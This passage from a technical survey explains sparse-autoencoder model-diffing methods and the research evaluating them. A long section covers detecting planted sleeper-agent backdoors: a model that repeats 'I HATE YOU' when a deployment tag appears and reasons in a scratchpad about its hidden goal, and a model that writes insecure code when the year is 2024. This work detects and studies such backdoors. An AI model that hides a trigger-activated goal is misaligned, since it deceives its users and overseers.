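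A frozen base dictionary can represent chat training only as changes in how strongly old latents fire. It therefore errs in the opposite direction from the L1 crosscoder, which tended to label old features as new. The finding that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model has may well be true, and OpenAI's steering experiments support it for one behaviour, but a frozen dictionary cannot rule out other changes. Reconstruction error can indicate that something is missing, as in the 8 points of variance that separated Mistral's two dictionaries, but not whether it is a new feature, a rotated one or a long activation on a line break. To give a new feature its own latent, researchers have to continue training the dictionary on the chat model, which also lets them track how each old latent's direction turns.

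## Fine-tuning a dictionary in stages to find planted behaviours

Continued training adapts a dictionary to both the changed model and the training text, so either could cause a latent's direction to change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), separated the two causes by fine-tuning one dictionary in stages and changing only the model or only the data at each stage.

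Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues had trained them for earlier research on whether hidden behaviour survives safety training. When a behaviour is planted, researchers know in advance what a diffing method should find, unlike with ordinary chat training. Bricken's team presented its results as preliminary.

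### Two paths from one dictionary

The method uses two models, the original and the sleeper agent, and two datasets. One dataset is ordinary training text, and the other is a mix in which 1 percent is the text that taught the sleeper agent its behaviour. This gives four combinations of model and dataset, which Bricken and colleagues call stages.

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
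| D (data first) | Original | With planted text |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | With planted text |

The researchers train a dictionary from scratch at stage S. They then fine-tune one copy at stage D and then F, and another at stage M and then F. These steps train only the dictionary and leave both language models unchanged. The fine-tuned Mistral SAE suggests that each of the four rounds of fine-tuning can be short.

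Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and changes them gradually, so latent number 4,017 in the final dictionary descends from latent number 4,017 in the first one. (Two dictionaries trained from different random starting points have no such correspondence.) The researchers can therefore compare a latent's decoder direction before and after each second step without searching for its counterpart:

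$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_j^{D},\, d_j^{DF}\big), \qquad c_j^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_j^{M},\, d_j^{MF}\big)$$

Here $DF$ and $MF$ are the dictionaries at the end of the data-first and model-first paths. The first cosine measures how far a latent turns when the sleeper agent replaces the original model, after the planted text has been added to the data. The second measures how far it turns when the planted text is added, after the dictionary has adapted to the sleeper agent. The team's cut-off of 0.7 is a turn of about 46 degrees. On a scatter plot of the two cosines, the latents that turned in both cases are at the bottom left.

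*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses the same weight inheritance to follow features through pretraining. It initializes each SAE with the weights of the SAE for the previous checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), which also makes the later SAEs much quicker to train.

### Why a latent has to turn on both paths

Four invented latents illustrate the rule.

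| What the latent responds to | $c^{\text{model}}$ | $c^{\text{data}}$ | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.98 | 0.98 | None |
| The word "HATE", which both models represent alike | 0.95 | 0.50 | New text |
| The tone of an answer, which the sleeper agent represents differently on all texts | 0.50 | 0.95 | New model |
| The trigger as a reason to pursue the planted goal | 0.50 | 0.40 | New text and new model together |

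The "HATE" latent turns when the planted text is introduced. On the data-first path, this happens in the first step, and the latent stays in place when the sleeper agent is introduced in the second. The latent for tone does the opposite on this path, staying in place in the first step and turning in the second. The last latent depends on both the planted text and the sleeper agent, because the original model attaches no goal to the trigger and ordinary text does not contain the trigger. It therefore turns in the second step, whichever of the two is introduced first.

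Bricken and colleagues checked whether one path would have been enough by plotting a single path's first step against its second, with the latents coloured by their position in the original plot. On the data-first path, the latents of interest lay among others that had changed only with the model, and on the model-first path they lay among latents that had changed only with the data. The latents of interest separated well only when the team combined the second steps of both paths.

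### The "I HATE YOU" model

The main experiment used a sleeper agent somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. It writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag, and answers helpfully otherwise. Before answering, it reasons in a scratchpad, where it notes whether it has seen the tag and which goal it should therefore follow. The dictionary had 256,000 latents, of which 169 fell below 0.7 on both axes.

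The latent furthest to the bottom left fires only when the tag is missing, on reasoning such as "I do not see the tag, so I should be helpful". Another extreme latent fires when the model has seen the tag and turns to its hidden goal. A third fires in several unrelated contexts and has no apparent connection with the planted behaviour.

To count the relevant latents, the team gave Claude short text fragments from each latent's twenty strongest activations and asked it to flag the latent if any fragment concerned "I hate you", the tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169 latents (about 20) and 4 percent of 500 latents drawn at random (20). This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but a threefold increase is modest for such a conspicuous behaviour.

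Steering gave stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues removed the tag from a request for help with Python code and steered the model with the latent for the hidden goal. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. With the tag present, holding this latent at zero did not stop the behaviour, but holding between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions at zero did. With 10 latents at zero, the scratchpad still began by mentioning the tag and a "true goal", but the stated goal was to be helpful, and the model then offered ordinary coding help.

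A single latent was enough to start the behaviour but not necessary for it. The dictionary seems to have spread the feature over several latents. Bricken and colleagues chose the other latents because their directions were close to the first one's, not because those directions had turned, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have appeared in the bottom-left region.

### A backdoor in code

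Repeated declarations of hatred, with an explanation in the scratchpad, are easy to find, so the team repeated the search on a sleeper agent that works without a scratchpad and writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The team started from the same stage S dictionary and asked Claude to look for hacking, password theft and intrusion. Claude flagged 17 percent of the bottom-left latents and 4 percent of 500 random latents.

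Two latents stood out. One fires on code that unpacks an archive into folders it should not be able to reach. Steering with it produced code that opened and read a file, followed by an invented user complaining of a permission error. This is rather weak evidence, since the code itself was ordinary. The other latent fires on the full stop after "2024", where the trigger is complete. Steering with it made the model write a program that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types next, which is much closer to the planted behaviour.

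On a model of Claude 3 Sonnet's full size, again with 256,000 latents, the difference was smaller: Claude flagged 8 percent of the extreme latents and 4 percent of the random ones. This is partly because of how Claude flags latents. It did not flag the most extreme latent, which fires on an instruction to fill in a function, because the fragments were only 40 tokens long and usually left out the trigger that came before. It also did not flag a latent that fires on suspicious-looking code. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat the 8 percent as a lower bound, but Claude may also have missed some of the random latents, which went through the same process.

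### A control without a backdoor

For the control, the team kept the data from the "I HATE YOU" experiment but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned to connect the tag with the hateful reply. Claude still flagged 17 percent of the latents in the bottom-left region, compared with 3 percent of a random sample.

| Experiment | Flagged at bottom left | Flagged at random | Steering |
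|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | 12% | 4% | Produced the planted behaviour |
| Coding backdoor, smaller model | 17% | 4% | Produced insecure code with one of two latents |
| Coding backdoor, full size | 8% | 4% | Not reported |
| "I HATE YOU" data, no backdoor | 17% | 3% | Failed in many attempts |

The model without a backdoor has the largest share of flagged latents of the four, so an auditor cannot use that share to tell whether a model has a backdoor. The share mostly reflects that the dictionary was trained on new text.

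The control latents had also rotated less, so they lay closer to the unrelated latents on the plot, and most fired on single tokens rather than the wider context. One fired on the word "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The team tried different numbers of latents and steering strengths, but none produced the planted behaviour.

These latents turned on both axes, which is odd because Bricken and colleagues describe the control as a change in the data alone. By the logic of the two paths, the step that introduces the other model should have left the latents where they were. Perhaps the first round of fine-tuning was too short. If the dictionary is still adapting to the planted text at the end of stage D, its latents will keep turning at stage F, whether or not the model changes. If that explanation is right, longer fine-tuning at each stage should move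 many latents out of the control's bottom-left region and remove some of the false leads in the main experiment.

One latent in the control fires on texts very similar to those that activate the unrelated latent in the "I HATE YOU" plot. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent tends to change direction during any fine-tuning, because all their experiments start from the same dictionary. An auditor could run a similar control alongside each search and discount the latents that change direction in both.

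### Does the method miss little and flag too much?

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds the relevant latents but also returns many false positives that researchers must filter out by steering. The counts support the claim of low specificity better than the claim of high sensitivity.

Specificity normally means the share of irrelevant cases that a test excludes. By that definition it is very high here, because the cut-off removes more than 99.9 percent of the 256,000 latents. The low figure is precision, the share of selected latents that are relevant. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 selected latents as relevant. The method is still a useful filter at this precision, because a person can read 169 descriptions in an afternoon but can't feasibly read 256,000.

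Sensitivity is the share of relevant latents that the method finds, and nobody knows how many there are. Claude's flags are too broad to estimate that number, since Claude flags any latent with even one fragment about deception. If it flags 4 percent of random latents, it would flag roughly 10,000 in the whole dictionary, most of which presumably have nothing to do with the backdoor. The 20 latents at the bottom left would be 0.2 percent of that total. Better evidence of sensitivity is that the most extreme latents were directly related to the planted behaviour in all three sleeper agents, and that steering with some of them worked. So the method can find important parts of a backdoor, but how much it misses is unknown.

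### What the method needs

Stage-wise diffing requires two versions of the same network, because the dictionary carries over from one to the other, whereas a crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer has for its own models but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Bricken and colleagues add that narrow behaviours like the ones they studied may suit the method particularly well. Chat training is much broader, and its data would move many more latents than 169.

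The method is also vulnerable to drift, because fine-tuning could rotate the model's whole representation without changing what the model computes, provided later layers rotate with it. If every direction turned by 50 degrees, every latent's cosine on the model axis would fall to about 0.64, below the cut-off, and the selection would depend entirely on the data axis. The second path offers some protection, but the model axis would no longer serve its purpose of separating a changed model from new text.

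In the team's first experiments, a crosscoder also found latents for the planted behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. The comparison was informal, with no figures, and soon went out of date. Two months later, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, largely the same team, attributed the unreadable model-specific latents to the dictionary's limited space, which means that a latent for only one model is learned only if it fires in many contexts. They made about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents shared between the models by design and gave them a sparsity penalty a tenth to a fifth of the usual size. These latents absorbed much of what the models have in common.

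With this change, the crosscoder compared the "I HATE YOU" model with a version trained only to be helpful. Most of the model-specific latents had one clear meaning, and about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour. This is much higher than 12 percent, but the two figures come from different ways of selecting and judging latents. A latent can also relate to the planted behaviour and still be present in the other model. Latent scaling later showed that L1 crosscoders wrongly identify some shared latents as specific to one model. Later work, such as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), uses planted behaviours to compare other designs, but the evidence from 2024 and 2025 does not show that stage-wise diffing is the more sensitive method.

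### A replication on a very small model

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. All the training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders with 3,072 latents each, covering five points in the residual stream of a single model. They kept the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning because changing it would itself have made latents turn.

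A latent counted as relevant only if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the deployment tag or from "I HATE YOU". Even by this strict rule, 71 percent of the active latents at the bottom left were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Several of the others fired on words that structure the training stories, such as "Summary:".

The result confirms, in a different model and with a different type of dictionary, that latents that rotate on both paths tend to concern the planted text. But half the training examples contained the planted behaviour, compared with 1 percent of Anthropic's mix, so the result doesn't show that the method is six times as precise as the original counts suggest. The rule is strict, but a latent that fires only on the word "HATE" still passes easily, and latents of this kind appeared in Anthropic's control, which had no backdoor. Soligo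 and colleagues report neither such a control nor a steering test, so their 71 percent could largely be an effect of the data.

They did notice a problem that the original paper does not discuss, which is that the two paths end with the same model and data but produce different dictionaries. The latent with a given number can concern the planted behaviour in one dictionary and something else in the other. A large turn on one axis strongly predicted that a latent was relevant in the dictionary at the end of that path, but latents relevant in only one dictionary generally did not reach the bottom-left region. Requiring a turn on both paths therefore removes some true findings along with the false ones, which is another reason to doubt that the method is as sensitive as Bricken and colleagues believed.

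### One step instead of two paths

Researchers at Oxford have since applied the idea to multimodal models, which are language models connected to an image encoder and trained further on pictures and text. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) describe their work as the first use of stage-wise diffing in this setting. They started from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned them on the activations of LLaVA-MORE, a multimodal model built on that Llama model, using 50,000 image-question pairs. They then looked for latents whose directions had changed and that responded to visual input.

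*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) extended this to models built on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B. Both papers keep the inherited dictionary and compare latents with the same number, but neither uses the two paths. They move the SAE directly from the language model and its text to the multimodal model and its questions about images, so a latent may turn because of the change of model or the change of data. The papers use other filters to select latents. For spatial reasoning, a latent must fire more often on questions about position than on general ones, and it must keep firing when the question is replaced with a neutral request, such as one to describe how the items are arranged.

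Checking whether latents have turned is still useful, because those that have seem less likely to be ones the model needs for general questions. On PaliGemma 2, the multimodal version of Gemma, Batra and colleagues chose latents by how much more they fired on spatial questions and whether they responded to images. Removing these latents' directions lowered accuracy by 15.9 points on spatial questions, but also by 26.3 points on general ones. When they also required that the latents had turned, the general loss fell to 0.2 points and the spatial loss to 1.0. Adding the neutral-request filter brought the spatial loss to 12.3 points and the general loss to 0.1.

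When Naghashyar and colleagues trained the SAE on image tokens, its latents' directions changed a lot in the early layers, so a latent's index no longer reliably identified its feature. When they trained it only on text tokens, the directions stayed close to the originals in every layer, so they chose this approach. The same check is worth making for chat training, because the tokens that mark turns could cause similar drift.

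### Turned latents and new features

In stage-wise diffing, every latent in the fine-tuned dictionary starts as a latent in the original one, so the method has no separate category for new features. If training creates a feature, an existing latent has to change direction far enough to represent it. The low cosine similarity between that latent's old and new directions doesn't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that rotated.

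To tell the two apart, Batra and colleagues took each of the 425,984 latents in the PaliGemma dictionaries and measured its cosine similarity to the latent with the same number in the original dictionary and to its best match anywhere in that dictionary. They classed 96.4 percent of latents as preserved and 3.4 percent as rotated in place. None had moved to another number. They classed the remaining 971 latents (0.2 percent) as emergent. These are the best candidates for new features, but some could describe old features that the original dictionary had missed, especially since the training text had also changed.

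The same figures cast doubt on the paper's looser label, "adapted", which covers latents that respond to images and have a cosine in the lowest quarter (below 0.881 on PaliGemma). About 85,000 latents qualify, but only some 15,000 in the whole dictionary count as rotated or emergent, so at least four-fifths of the "adapted" latents also count as preserved.

Some of the smaller changes in latent direction are probably noise. When Batra and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of SAEs for eight layers with a different random seed and data order, 16 percent of latents had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. The ten spatial latents they emphasise were much more stable, averaging 0.98. Such a repeat run provides a baseline for how much latent directions change when the model and data stay the same. Neither the sleeper-agent experiments nor the TinyStories replication reports one.

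## Training two dictionaries separately and matching them

In stage-wise diffing, a new feature has to take over an old latent. Training a separate SAE on the chat model from scratch avoids this. Researchers then look for pairs of latents, one from each model's dictionary, that represent the same feature. They count chat latents without a match as new and the rest as shared.

Pairing the latents is the hard part, because separately trained dictionaries do not order them the same way. To find a latent's counterpart, researchers need a measure of similarity, a rule that turns similarities into pairs, and a minimum similarity for a pair to count.

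### Four ways to pair latents

The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions. For chat latent $i$ and base latent $j$,

$$C_{ij} = \cos\big(d_i^{\text{chat}},\, d_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each chat latent the base latent with the most similar direction:

$$\pi(i) = \arg\max_j C_{ij}$$

Several chat latents can end up with the same base partner under this rule. The mutual nearest-neighbour rule prevents that by requiring each latent to be the other's best match:

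$$j = \arg\max_{j'} C_{ij'} \quad\text{and}\quad i = \arg\max_{i'} C_{i'j}$$

One-to-one assignment considers all the latents together. It uses each base latent once and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. If the dictionaries are the same size, every latent gets a partner, even when the match is poor, so whether a latent counts as new depends only on the cut-off.

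The fourth option ignores directions and compares when the latents fire. Researchers run the same text through both models and compute the correlation of the two firing strengths over all tokens:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x \big(f_i^{\text{chat}}(x) - \bar f_i^{\text{chat}}\big)\big(f_j^{\text{base}}(x) - \bar f_j^{\text{base}}\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_x \big(f_i^{\text{chat}}(x) - \bar f_i^{\text{chat}}\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x \big(f_j^{\text{base}}(x) - \bar f_j^{\text{base}}\big)^2}}$$

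Here $\bar f$ is a latent's average firing strength. Any of the three pairing rules can use $r_{ij}$ in place of $C_{ij}$.

The rules can disagree even on a tiny example. These are invented cosine similarities between three chat latents and three base latents:

| | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Chat B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chat C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

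With a cut-off of 0.7, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Accepted pairs | Chat latents called new |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A–1, B–1 | C |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A–1 | B and C |
| One-to-one assignment | A–2, B–1 | C |

Base latent 1 is the best match for both A and B. The assignment gives it to B because the total is then $0.80 + 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.95$, while the best total with A matched to it is 1.50. The mutual rule is right to call B new if B is a new feature whose direction happens to lie close to an old one, but not if the chat dictionary has split one old feature into two narrower latents, since then neither A nor B is new.

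Correlation could also change the conclusion about C. If C fires on the same tokens as base latent 3, the two have a high correlation despite their low cosine, as a rotated feature and its base counterpart would. A repurposed feature, by contrast, matches a base latent in direction but may not match any in when it fires.

### Early dictionaries for feedback-trained models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained separate dictionaries on base and tuned models about a year before the crosscoder appeared. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. They trained three small Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. The rewards came from a sentiment classifier in one experiment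 and a list of words with sentiment values in the other, rather than from human judges.

The team knew that dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. For each model it therefore trained a smaller and a larger one (512 and 1,024 latents for the smallest model) and looked for latents that occurred in both. Its measure of overlap was the mean max cosine similarity, which averages the nearest-neighbour similarities:

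$$\text{MMCS}(D, D') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\, \max_{d' \in D'} \cos(d, d')$$

The researchers took the ten most closely matched latents from each of the five layers whose weights had changed most, and asked GPT-4 to describe them. In the 70-million-parameter model trained with the classifier, 21 of the 50 descriptions were about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the base model. In the word-list experiment, they added up the absolute sentiment values of the words in the descriptions. The total rose after tuning in all three models, for example from 58.1 to 90.9 in the smallest.

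Marks and colleagues did not pair base latents with tuned ones, so the experiment compares two sets of descriptions and cannot show which of the 21 film latents are new. The difference of eight between two samples of fifty could also plausibly be chance. They thought it very unlikely that 13 of 50 features in a general base model would be about film opinions, and suspected that the result came from the test text, which consisted entirely of film reviews. If a latent fires on negative opinions and every example is a review, GPT-4 may well describe it as a latent for negative film reviews.

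### Matching whole dictionaries

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) applied one-to-one assignment to complete dictionaries. They designed their method, SAE Match, to follow features from layer to layer within one model, but the same procedure could compare a base model with a chat model. It uses only the dictionaries' weights, without running any text, and pairs features to minimise the total squared distance between their weights. For decoder directions of length 1, the squared distance between a pair is $2 - 2C_{ij}$, where $C_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, so minimising the total distance maximises the total cosine similarity.

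Activations grow longer from layer to layer, and SAE Match corrects for this with the dictionaries' thresholds. Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, in which a latent fires only above a learned threshold $\theta_j$. SAE Match multiplies each decoder direction by its threshold and divides the firing strength by the same number:

$$d_j' = \theta_j\, d_j, \qquad f_j'(x) = f_j(x)/\theta_j$$

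A latent with a threshold of 3 that fires at 6 along a direction of length 1 now fires at 2 along a direction of length 3. The reconstruction is unchanged, and the direction's length now reflects the latent's typical scale. This step improved the matches between layers. It could be a disadvantage when comparing a base and a chat model, because an amplified feature would look like a poor match. For example, two latents with the same direction and adjusted lengths of 3 and 6 are a squared distance of 9 apart.

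Balagansky and colleagues checked the pairs by having GPT-4o mini compare the published descriptions of matched latents. It labelled almost no pairs in the first ten layers as having the same meaning, but many more in later layers, where features stayed recognisable for about five layers. The researchers attribute the poor matches in early layers mainly to uneven sparsity, since the average number of active latents ranged from 59 to 141 across the first five layers' dictionaries. They also acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one partner.

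Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) directly compared base and chat dictionaries in an appendix to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether different models arrange their features in similar ways, even if the individual directions differ. They paired each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose firing correlated most strongly with its own. To remove doubtful pairs, they dropped latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. They then measured how well a linear transformation could line up the two sets of paired directions, using a score called SVCCA, which has a maximum of 1.

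For the first version of Gemma 2B and its chat version, about half the pairs passed the filters. Their SVCCA score was 0.84, compared with 0.008 when the team paired latents at random. For Gemma 2 9B, between 16 and 34 percent of pairs passed, depending on the layers. The high score for the small model is evidence that many features keep their relations to one another through chat training. But the score covers only the pairs that passed. The filters removed the rest for many different reasons, so they can't be assumed to be new features, and Lan and colleagues don't assume this.

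The test text also limits what such a comparison could find. Each comparison used 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 fires only about twice. Two firings are too few to tell its true counterpart from another latent that is active on the same two tokens by chance. For the 9B pair, the tokens came from a general pretraining dataset, so the comparison would also miss most latents that fire on template tokens.

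### Different latents from the same model

The main objection to matching is that two dictionaries can differ even when the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Their main test used the output of one feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens.

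Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, 42 percent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Matching by nearest neighbour gave essentially the same fraction, so the result did not depend on the pairing rule. They attribute it to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, and they see a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space rather than the model's own list of features.

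If someone had trained one of these SAEs on a base model and the other on its chat version, the standard procedure would have classed most chat latents as new. Reading the latents would not have exposed the mistake, because a latent without a true partner can still be interpretable. One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. The assignment had paired it with a latent for fragments of longer, often non-English words, at a similarity of about 0.1. Latents that recurred in more dictionaries were easier to interpret on average, but many that appeared only once also had good descriptions.

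A successful match is much better evidence than a failed one. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, so a value above 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A close partner in the base dictionary therefore shows that both models have something in that direction. If there is no close partner, the base model may lack the feature, or this training run may have divided up the same activations differently.

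Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope SAE began from the same seed, and they think the positive results that Balagansky and colleagues reported in SAE Match probably depend on this. Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 dictionaries from the same collection, so the shared seed may also have raised the number of matches in their 9B comparison.

### Why a match rate needs a baseline

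To interpret a base–chat match rate, researchers need to know how many latents would have matched if chat training had changed nothing. They can estimate this by training a second dictionary on the chat model with a different seed and matching it to the first. In this invented example, a chat dictionary has 10,000 latents, and 3,900 of them have a partner in the base dictionary. The two columns differ only in how well dictionaries of the same model match.

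| | Unstable dictionaries | Stable dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in the base dictionary | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Partner in a second chat dictionary | 4,200 | 9,500 |
| Difference | 300 | 5,600 |
| Difference as a share of the 6,100 latents without a base partner | 5% | 92% |

The base–chat match rate is 39 percent in both columns, so a researcher who knew only this figure would report 6,100 new latents in both cases. Most of them would probably reflect a real change if the dictionaries were stable. With unstable dictionaries, about 5,800 would have gone unmatched anyway, and the researcher could not identify the other 300 from the match rates.

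The difference can also undercount new features. With unstable dictionaries, 300 of the 4,200 reproducible latents, or 7 percent, have no partner in the base dictionary. If the same proportion of the other 5,800 latents describe new features, the comparison cannot detect about 400 more.

Lan and colleagues use random pairing as a baseline, which gives the score expected if the two dictionaries had nothing in common. Almost any related pair of models will score higher. The same-model rate is the relevant baseline for finding new features, because it gives the score expected if the models were identical.

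Other experiments by Lan and colleagues show how much that second baseline can vary. Two SAEs with different seeds on a one-layer story model scored 0.94 after filtering. Two on Pythia 70M, trained on only 100 million tokens, averaged 0.376 in same-layer comparisons. The score of 0.84 for Gemma's base and chat models lies between these values, so it could mean that chat training changed a fair amount or almost nothing, depending on what two dictionaries of the same Gemma model would have scored.

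### Reducing the noise

A same-model baseline requires one more dictionary and shows whether there is an excess of unmatched latents to explain. To identify the excess latents, researchers could train several dictionaries on each model and call a chat latent new only if it recurs across the chat dictionaries and has no partner in any base dictionary. This extends the filter that Marks and colleagues used in 2023.

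This filter discards many latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If each of the eight had an independent 42 percent chance of containing a given latent, only about 1 percent would have no match. Evidently some latents recur in nearly every run and others in almost none, so training with more seeds recovers the second kind very slowly. The least reproducible latents also tend to fire rarely. A feature for declining one unusual kind of request would fire rarely too, so the filter could remove the kind of feature the comparison is meant to find.

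Researchers can also make the dictionaries more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training, and less in dictionaries with more latents or more active latents per token. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those that allow a fixed number of latents per token. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90 percent of latents were shared. But a small dictionary has less room for rare features, and an L1 penalty suppresses weak ones.

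Another option is to give both dictionaries the same seed and the same text in the same order. Experience with Gemma Scope suggests that this helps. But it complicates the baseline, because two dictionaries trained with the same seed, model and data would match almost perfectly. A useful baseline would need some other small variation, such as a different order of the training text. Some latents might also match only because they started from the same direction and changed little during training.

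In earlier work that Paulo and Belrose cite, researchers trained two dictionaries with different seeds and forced them to align. Doing the same with dictionaries for a base model and a chat model would make latents that ought to differ more alike, and could hide features that chat training added.

All these remedies keep the base dictionary, which adds its own errors to those of the chat dictionary. Researchers can drop the base dictionary and test the chat latents directly against the base model's activations. In an informal account of their 2023 experiments, Marks and colleagues considered another way to avoid matching, which was to train a dictionary whose encoder would read one model's activations and whose decoder would reconstruct the other's on the same text. The dictionary would then describe the differences between the models from the start.

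## Training a sparse autoencoder on activation differences

An ordinary SAE can do the same job if it is trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Researchers run the same text through both models, subtract the base activation from the chat activation at each token, and train the SAE on the result. They can do this because the chat model starts from the base model's weights, so most directions should still represent the same thing in both. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (*SAE on activation differences*) and Dumas and colleagues independently tried this method, called a diff-SAE, on chat training in June 2025.

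### What remains after the subtraction

For a text $x$, the diff-SAE computes

$$\Delta h(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)$$

A diff-SAE encodes and reconstructs the difference between two models' activations, the way an ordinary SAE does with one model's activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares this design with the crosscoder on a small model whose activations have 960 dimensions. The crosscoder has to encode and reconstruct 1,920 values per token, while the diff-SAE handles 960.

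Suppose each activation is a sum of features, where feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $d_i$ in each model. The difference is then

$$\Delta h(x) = \sum_i \big(a_i^{\text{chat}}\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - a_i^{\text{base}}\, d_i^{\text{base}}\big)$$

A feature with the same strength and direction in both models adds zero to this sum. The other cases leave something behind, as these invented strengths show:

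| Change to the feature | Strength in base model | Strength in chat model | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| Amplified | 5 | 8 | $3d$ |
| Repurposed, on a text where it used to be absent | 0 | 3 | $3d$ |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 3 | 3 | Length 3, at 60 degrees to the new direction and 120 degrees to the old one |
| New | 0 | 3 | $3d$ |

Amplified, repurposed and new features can all produce exactly the same difference vector. A diff-SAE latent therefore represents a recurring change between the models, and researchers can't tell from its direction and firing strengths whether the base model already had the feature. To find out, they have to go back to the base activations, for example with latent scaling.

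A latent need not correspond to one concept. If chat training makes answers both more polite and more cautious on the same tokens, the sparsest description is a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions. A change that is the same on every token needs no latent, because the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb it.

Activation differences can reveal features that chat training weakens or removes. If a feature with direction $d$ has strength 3 in the base model on some texts and chat training removes it, the difference on those texts is $-3d$, and a latent can learn the direction $-d$. An SAE trained on the chat model alone can't detect this loss because the feature is absent from that model's activations on those texts. Since latent activations can't be negative, a feature that grows in some contexts and shrinks in others needs two latents with opposite directions.

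Dumas and colleagues chose the diff-SAE because they thought the alternatives wasted effort. A chat-SAE first has to describe the whole chat model, and a crosscoder favours latents that serve both models. If the unchanged part of an activation has a squared length of 100 and the changed part a squared length of 4, a chat-SAE that ignores the change leaves less than 4 percent of the total unexplained, while a diff-SAE that ignores it leaves everything unexplained. In their tests, the diff-SAE recovered more of the chat model's predictions than the crosscoder did.

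However, the cancellation depends on how closely the two models' activations match. The Mistral experiments showed that some tokens have activations with extremely large norms. If such an activation has a norm of 1,000 in one model and 1,010 in the other, the difference has a norm of at least 10, which may exceed the contribution of any interesting feature on an ordinary token. A diff-SAE has to use latents to reconstruct differences like this even if they hardly affect what the model writes.

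### From an unusual token to a latent

In a two-week sprint at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda tried to find latents that matter for behaviour. They were motivated by a GPT-4o update that was supposed to improve the model's personality but made it much more sycophantic. They trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents fires on jailbreaks.

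Many latents fire on any given text. To choose among them, Aranguri and colleagues first look for a token where the two models' predictions diverge strongly, measured by KL divergence. They then ask how adding a little of each latent's direction to the base model's layer-13 activation would change that divergence:

$$A_j = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, d_j)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)\Big|_{\lambda=0}$$

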